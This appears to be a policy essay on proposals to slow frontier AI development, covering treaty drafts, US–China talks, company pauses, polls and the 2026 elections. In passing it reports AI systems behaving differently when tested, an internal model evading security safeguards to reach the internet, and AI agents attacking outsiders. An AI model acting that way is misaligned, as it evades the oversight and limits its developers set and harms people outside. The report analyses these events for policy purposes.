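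- The draft mainly controls training. If a model that already exists could do great harm, or could carry out much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it, which would require more intrusive inspections.

The third problem has become more pressing since the draft came out. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of the work on Anthropic's AI research, by the company's measure. An agreement signed now might already have to limit which chips may run the best existing models, and for what purposes.

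Scher and colleagues also accept that neither government was worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as support grows. In the game, this would raise $p$, each side's confidence in the other, before either has to give up much. That order is sensible if the transition is slow, but if the window is 17 months, the stages would have to follow one another faster than they have in most arms control.

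### Christiano's case for slowing now

In his third Hinton Lecture, Christiano discussed how transparency, safety standards shared between companies, and international coordination could lower the risk, and what slowing down would involve. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later, when it matters most. He is less committed than MIRI to a halt lasting decades, though he says developers may need to stop altogether if they continue on their present path.

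In his interview with Patel, he specifies that companies would pause algorithmic progress (better methods for building and training models) until they could protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He worries that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A company that saw its models going wrong would then have little reason to stop, because China could carry on with the same models.

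Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies. He suggests that Congress require companies to secure their models against theft before they train more powerful ones. A company can also improve its security alone. Doing so costs money and inconveniences its researchers, but it doesn't make the company fall behind the way halting development would.

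The length of the pause would depend on its purpose. thezvi summarises Christiano as wanting it to last until both security and alignment are ready. Companies know roughly how to improve security, even if stopping a determined government is extremely hard. Nobody knows how long alignment would take, so a pause that waits for it could become something like MIRI's.

The usual argument for delaying a pause is that it would be more useful later. Researchers could study the systems that matter instead of weaker ones, and AI could do much of the safety work. People would also agree more readily that the systems were dangerous once they could see how powerful they were. On this view, a company with a six-month lead can use it up only once, so it shouldn't do so by pausing to study today's models.

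Suppose a month's pause at the critical time is worth three months' pause now, and that an early pause has an 80% chance of happening and a late one has a chance $x$. The late pause is the better choice only if $3x$ is greater than 0.8, or $x$ is above about 27%. These figures are invented, but Christiano's argument is largely that $x$ is low. Companies might not notice the critical time, and their systems might leak. A six-month lead would also shrink to about 18 days if both sides were progressing ten times as fast as they are today.

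The two pauses needn't compete, because a slowdown now could make a late pause more likely to succeed. If it raised the chance of success from 20% to 50%, then on these figures it would add 0.9 through the later pause alone, more than the early pause is worth by itself. This is the best reason for Christiano's order, but the slowdown would have this effect only if companies spent the time on security and governance.

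Scher and colleagues add that a ban on training comes too late once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Secret state-run data centres probably didn't exist on a large scale when they wrote, but governments may build them as they come to see AI as decisive.

A dangerous model could meet a shared safety standard that only requires passing tests, because AI systems can detect when people are testing them and may behave differently. Rules about training methods, monitoring and security would depend less on how a model behaves in a test.

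### What a slowdown could make worse

Most people first object that hidden projects would catch up while honest developers waited. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. But secrecy limits a project's size. A hidden project with 2% of a leading company's chips would need 50 years to do a year's worth of the company's training, or less than four if its software became three times as efficient each year. Limits on chips can therefore hold back a hidden project for long only if better methods aren't spreading too. A pause at the leading companies would help slow that spread, since followers learn from what the leaders publish, sell or fail to protect.

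A second worry is that chips would pile up during a pause, so that progress would leap forward when the pause ended. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a three-year pause would leave developers with eight times as much computing power. In the earlier model of research with limited chips, this would raise the maximum speed of automated research from 32 times today's to 256 times. The danger is greatest if the pause restricts algorithms but not chips. The extra chips would have existed without the pause too, but the pause would add a sudden jump. Governments could avoid most of that jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps afterwards, provided that everyone complied. They could also limit chip production during the pause, and companies might buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't use them to train larger models.

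Others fear what governments would do with the power to enforce a ban. At an event in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that monitors training and tracks researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared control between countries.

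Hodak's objection is weaker against a ban that starts early. Few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so inspectors could leave nearly everyone alone. If governments waited until a dangerous model could be trained at home, they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers or give up on the ban. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Tracking researchers is harder to defend, since it targets people for what they know. An executive council of two governments would also have a lot of power over every other country.

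Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a figure invented for illustration, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, which would justify a delay of about 13 years. The sceptic from the earlier example, who thought an effective response would cut the risk by only 0.3 points, would accept four years. A 30-year halt would have to cut the risk by 2.25 points. Even people who think the risk is fairly small could therefore support a slowdown of a year or two, but justifying a halt of decades requires either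 a higher estimate of the risk or more weight on future generations.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of stopping too much is tiny compared with the danger of stopping too little. She also doubts that people would stop AI for an extremely long time, because a technology this useful would be hard to forget. She is probably right that people would remember it, but they might not agree that it had become safe enough to resume. Some of the institutions that enforced the halt might also not want to give up their powers.

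### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, which any such agreement needs, have been talking about AI on and off since 2024. They held their first intergovernmental dialogue on it in Geneva that May, and China used it to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 часа's *Радио Китай*. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

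At their Washington summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November. China's foreign ministry listed the agreement in an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen, where the two sides would share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

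Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence but didn't go into its definition.

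The leaders' exchange therefore took place in the promised month. But accounts of the summit don't describe a separate working session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials compared testing methods, as Bessent had said they would.

Nothing announced so far limits how fast either country develops AI. The military rule concerns the use of AI in war, so a country could follow it while racing to superintelligence. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition, and that the United States had to stay ahead.

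The incident channel could still help with the first steps towards verification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably appoint technical staff to handle them. Each government would then have a way to find out what its own companies were doing, which it would need for any later limits. The channel would also give each side evidence that the other has seen the same danger. But governments would use it to report accidents after they happen, and each would decide what to send. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may have been close to the most the relationship can bear.

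American limits on China's access to chips could make a treaty easier in some ways and harder in others. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would improve America's position if it ever wanted a treaty. There would also be fewer chips in China to count. But Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. MIRI's plan for tracking new chips depends on there being very few companies in the supply chain. If China makes its own chips, other countries will find it much harder to count them without China's help.

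The next chance for the two leaders to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Exchanging chip counts, or agreeing on a threshold for reporting when AI takes over most of a company's research, would improve $p$ more than another statement that humans should remain in control. Either would require Trump to share information with China, which he said in September he would rather not open up to.

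## What public alarm has changed so far

Neither leader is likely to share such information without pressure at home, and governments don't always act on such pressure. In 1987, they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, 28 months after a paper reported the ozone hole. But the nuclear arms race continued in the 1980s even though most Americans supported a halt.

### The ozone treaty and the nuclear freeze

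In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation, was thinning drastically over Antarctica every spring. Chemists already suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone. In September 1987, about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They signed it before there was proof that CFCs were causing the thinning. An expedition that found strong evidence of this released its first results two weeks later.

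Governments had a head start because diplomats had agreed on a framework treaty shortly before the ozone hole became public. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, so a country gained little by staying out.

Like CFC production, AI development is concentrated in a few companies, and a catastrophe would affect every country. But AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell in place of more capable models, and no instrument measures the danger of AI the way ground stations and satellites measured ozone. The incentive to defect is also stronger. A country that kept making CFCs could hope only for a slightly larger chemical industry, while a country that races alone to superintelligence may expect to dominate the others.

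The nuclear freeze movement grew from a 1980 proposal by Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that year voters approved a freeze in all but one of the states that held a referendum on it. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting a freeze, but the Senate didn't.

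President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze and won 49 of 50 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported it. Polls typically put support for a freeze at around 70%. If that was true of voters, at least 29% of them must have favoured a freeze and also chosen Reagan, who won 59% of the vote. Other issues mattered more to these voters. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians dispute how much the protests contributed, since the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then.

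People who want to slow AI face the same objection the nuclear freeze movement did, that a rival will carry on. The freeze movement had some advantages AI campaigners lack. Its supporters had one simple demand, and satellites could already count missile silos. The American and Soviet governments also controlled the weapons, whereas private companies with shareholders build the most advanced AI.

### The appeals of 2023

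In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause for at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

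The May statement on extinction, which company leaders signed, made no specific demands, but governments responded within months. In July, seven companies made voluntary promises about testing and security at the White House. In October, a presidential order required companies to report training runs that used more than $10^{26}$ operations. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above a hundredth of that level. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, a public body, to test advanced models.

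The order is no longer in force, but the British institute still tests leading models. The alarm of 2023 therefore left at least one government better able to examine AI, though no government or company slowed AI development. Even that gain may be due as much to ChatGPT's sudden popularity as to the two appeals.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to pausing to give institutions time to prepare, because legislators can draft laws and engineers can design inspection methods without a powerful model to study. If somebody had proposed a European-style law when the letter came out, and it had taken 39 months to come into force, it would have been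 in place by the summer of 2026.

### From July to September 2026

The alarm of 2026 has had more effect on the companies.

| Date | Event | Main cause | Whom it binds | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 and January 2027 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take effect | Legislators' concern before 2026 | Large developers, by law | No direct effect |
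| July 2026 | Employees publish an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Insiders | Nobody | No direct effect |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses some of its work on two occasions | Security incidents | Nobody; OpenAI decides when to resume | Some delay at one company |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | An insider | Nobody | No direct effect |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Faster AI research and the Hugging Face attack, by his account | Nobody | No direct effect |
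| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Probably a mixture | Nobody; it is voluntary | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay and a waiting period | The company's own decision | Nobody; Anthropic can change both | At least six weeks for one model |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | The company's own decision | Nobody | None yet |

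Incidents were the most direct cause of OpenAI's pauses. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks. Business Standard reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage may not have lasted long, since HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* links to a report that OpenAI has already released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

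Amodei's September essay had a less direct cause. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. One was the July attack, and the other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with goals similar to those in the attack could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

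Neither reason is public opinion, but the public mood may have made the essay easier to publish. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's resignation had already brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had then echoed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. Amodei also took the title of the employees' letter as his slogan. This looks like the chain of speakers in Granovetter's model, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for someone with more to lose to speak too. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. They could hardly have changed their minds about AI that quickly, so they had probably been waiting for someone else to go first.

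The agreement didn't extend to the US and Chinese governments, whose help a coordinated slowdown would need. Trump rejected the proposal, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

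Commercial interest could also explain some of this. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A leader benefits from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself, which would be good advice even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

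Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks financial incentives discourage AI companies from calling for restraint. AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to do this.

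### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following.

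Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Public alarm in November can't have prompted it either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it had "recently" put off pretraining a model for more than a month. Anthropic therefore decided on the delay before the elections of 3 November and before its shares started trading. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

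Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm. The rise doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, since funds that track the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock at the day's close.

Anthropic's six-week delay is short compared with the time Amodei thinks alignment needs. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time, at one company whose progress had already sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It thought AI assistance explained much of the increase.

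The second measure is aimed at the feedback loop itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The researchers can go on using the previous model, so they lose less than 14 days. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days costs

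$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress. With $s = 1.25$, a 14-day wait costs about three days. With $s = 2$, it costs a week. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. That would cost 12 to 18 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second.

The wait usefully delays progress more when each new model speeds up research more. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. But it can never delay progress by more than its own length, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Some work, such as developing a method for finding out what a model has learned, could help researchers make the next model both safer and more capable.

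In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. His proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. UA.News reports that he would let a government agency block the training or use of models that reached a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws.

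His critics call this regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. Their suspicions grew in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while people are debating AI rules openly. The principles also seem hard on Anthropic, since they would apply first to companies with the most capable models. But a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one, so the details of a bill would matter more than its principles.

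thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that they would force a careless company to change. He adds that companies haven't fully kept their September promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. If a popular promise that mostly costs inconvenience loses some of its force within three months, a promise that costs market share is unlikely to last without a law behind it.

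OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Anthropic's proposal, calls for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. At the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what their models do.

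To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next at each of $N$ places, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity also depends on how the company splits the text. If a model gives a word a one-in-sixteen chance, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the company splits the word into two pieces and the model gives each a one-in-four chance, the perplexity falls to 4, although the model is no better.

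Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing a limit. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

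OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. Anthropic once made a more specific promise to pause and dropped it when rivals were close. OpenAI's commitment is easier to keep because OpenAI itself would judge whether people were still in control.

### What the autumn polls measured

A poll for Politico, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was probably the first after Coxon's resignation to ask directly about humanity's destruction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed two days later, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came at the end of the month. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC released theirs in October, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports.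 ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos also asked about extinction that autumn.

| Poll | Published | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 16 September | 2,064 US adults, online | The risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | 18 September | Americans | The pace of AI development | They want to slow it but not stop it |
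| Quinnipiac | 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | Autumn | Americans | The risk of human extinction from AI | 33% see a high risk |

Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 33% from ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos probably comes from the wording, since people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they consider unlikely. The three polls on survival are close if we count only the strongest answers, with 38% very concerned, 37% calling the risk significant or almost certain, and 33% calling it high. Roughly a third of Americans therefore seem to take the danger very seriously, and about another third are more mildly worried.

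Support for a halt also depends on the options a poll offers. When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause. People who wanted a slowdown had to pick one of those two. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% preferred to slow down, while only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

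These figures don't show that the public broadly recognizes a rapid transition. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans believed AI leaders mean it when they warn that AI could kill everyone, while 26% thought the warnings are marketing.

Only polls that repeated a question can show whether the events of 2026 changed people's minds. Quinnipiac asked three times whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, 53% did. Opinion on this question therefore shifted before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and barely changed afterwards.

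Views on the pace of AI seem fairly stable too, though the comparison is rougher. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 said AI was moving too fast, slightly more than AP-NORC found in October. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. Most Americans had wanted slower AI for three years, while companies mostly sped up. The companies began to slow down a little only after their own systems had attacked outsiders and their own employees had spoken publicly. This suggests that public concern by itself has had little direct effect on them.

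Concern about AI is only partly partisan so far, but it could become more so, which would make it harder for legislators to act on. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction from AI. AP-NORC found a wider gap on speed, with about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans saying that AI is developing too fast.

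### The November elections and Congress

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Several winning Democrats, including Ohio's Sherrod Brown, had campaigned on voters' unease about them. That unease is mostly not about extinction. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% of people in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, usually because of electricity costs or water use. Blocking data centres might slow AI development by limiting the supply of chips, but companies could build the centres elsewhere.

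AI mattered to many voters, but it's unclear how it ranked among their concerns. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polls in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. But a voter can have several major factors, and asking about one subject tends to make it seem more important. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to anger about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and to the president's party usually losing seats, so Democrats would probably have gained seats even if AI had not been an issue.

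Two rival groups spent heavily on AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light national regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic, Amodei and others | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors and executives |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
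| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future has the better record because it backed many candidates in safe seats, but it lost several of its riskier bets. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite millions of dollars from AI groups. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, calls this their largest bet of the general election. (A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates.) Leading the Future had more success in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

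The results may make legislators less afraid of the industry's money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI groups were already changing their tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will both sit in the new House.

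The laws these politicians wrote are the only enforceable measures in the 2026 sequence, and that summer's alarm didn't produce them, because the governors of California and New York had already signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither limits how fast a model may improve or improve itself. Companies may also treat them as paperwork. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another that it takes more seriously.

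The election hasn't changed federal law yet, because the new members take their seats in January 2027. Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive Democrats, wants AI to be a top priority for the new majority. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he spoke of protecting jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires", which could mean anything from employment law to a limit on AI self-improvement. A law that slowed AI would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but he can't run for president again, so he has less reason than most politicians to worry.

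Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony without him, and Senator Ed Markey has promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. A committee could use them to find out how much of a company's research is now done by AI, how long its latest pause really lasted, and what its staff said privately about the danger. Companies can contest subpoenas in court, sometimes for months, so a committee that wanted answers during 2027 would have to issue them early in the year.
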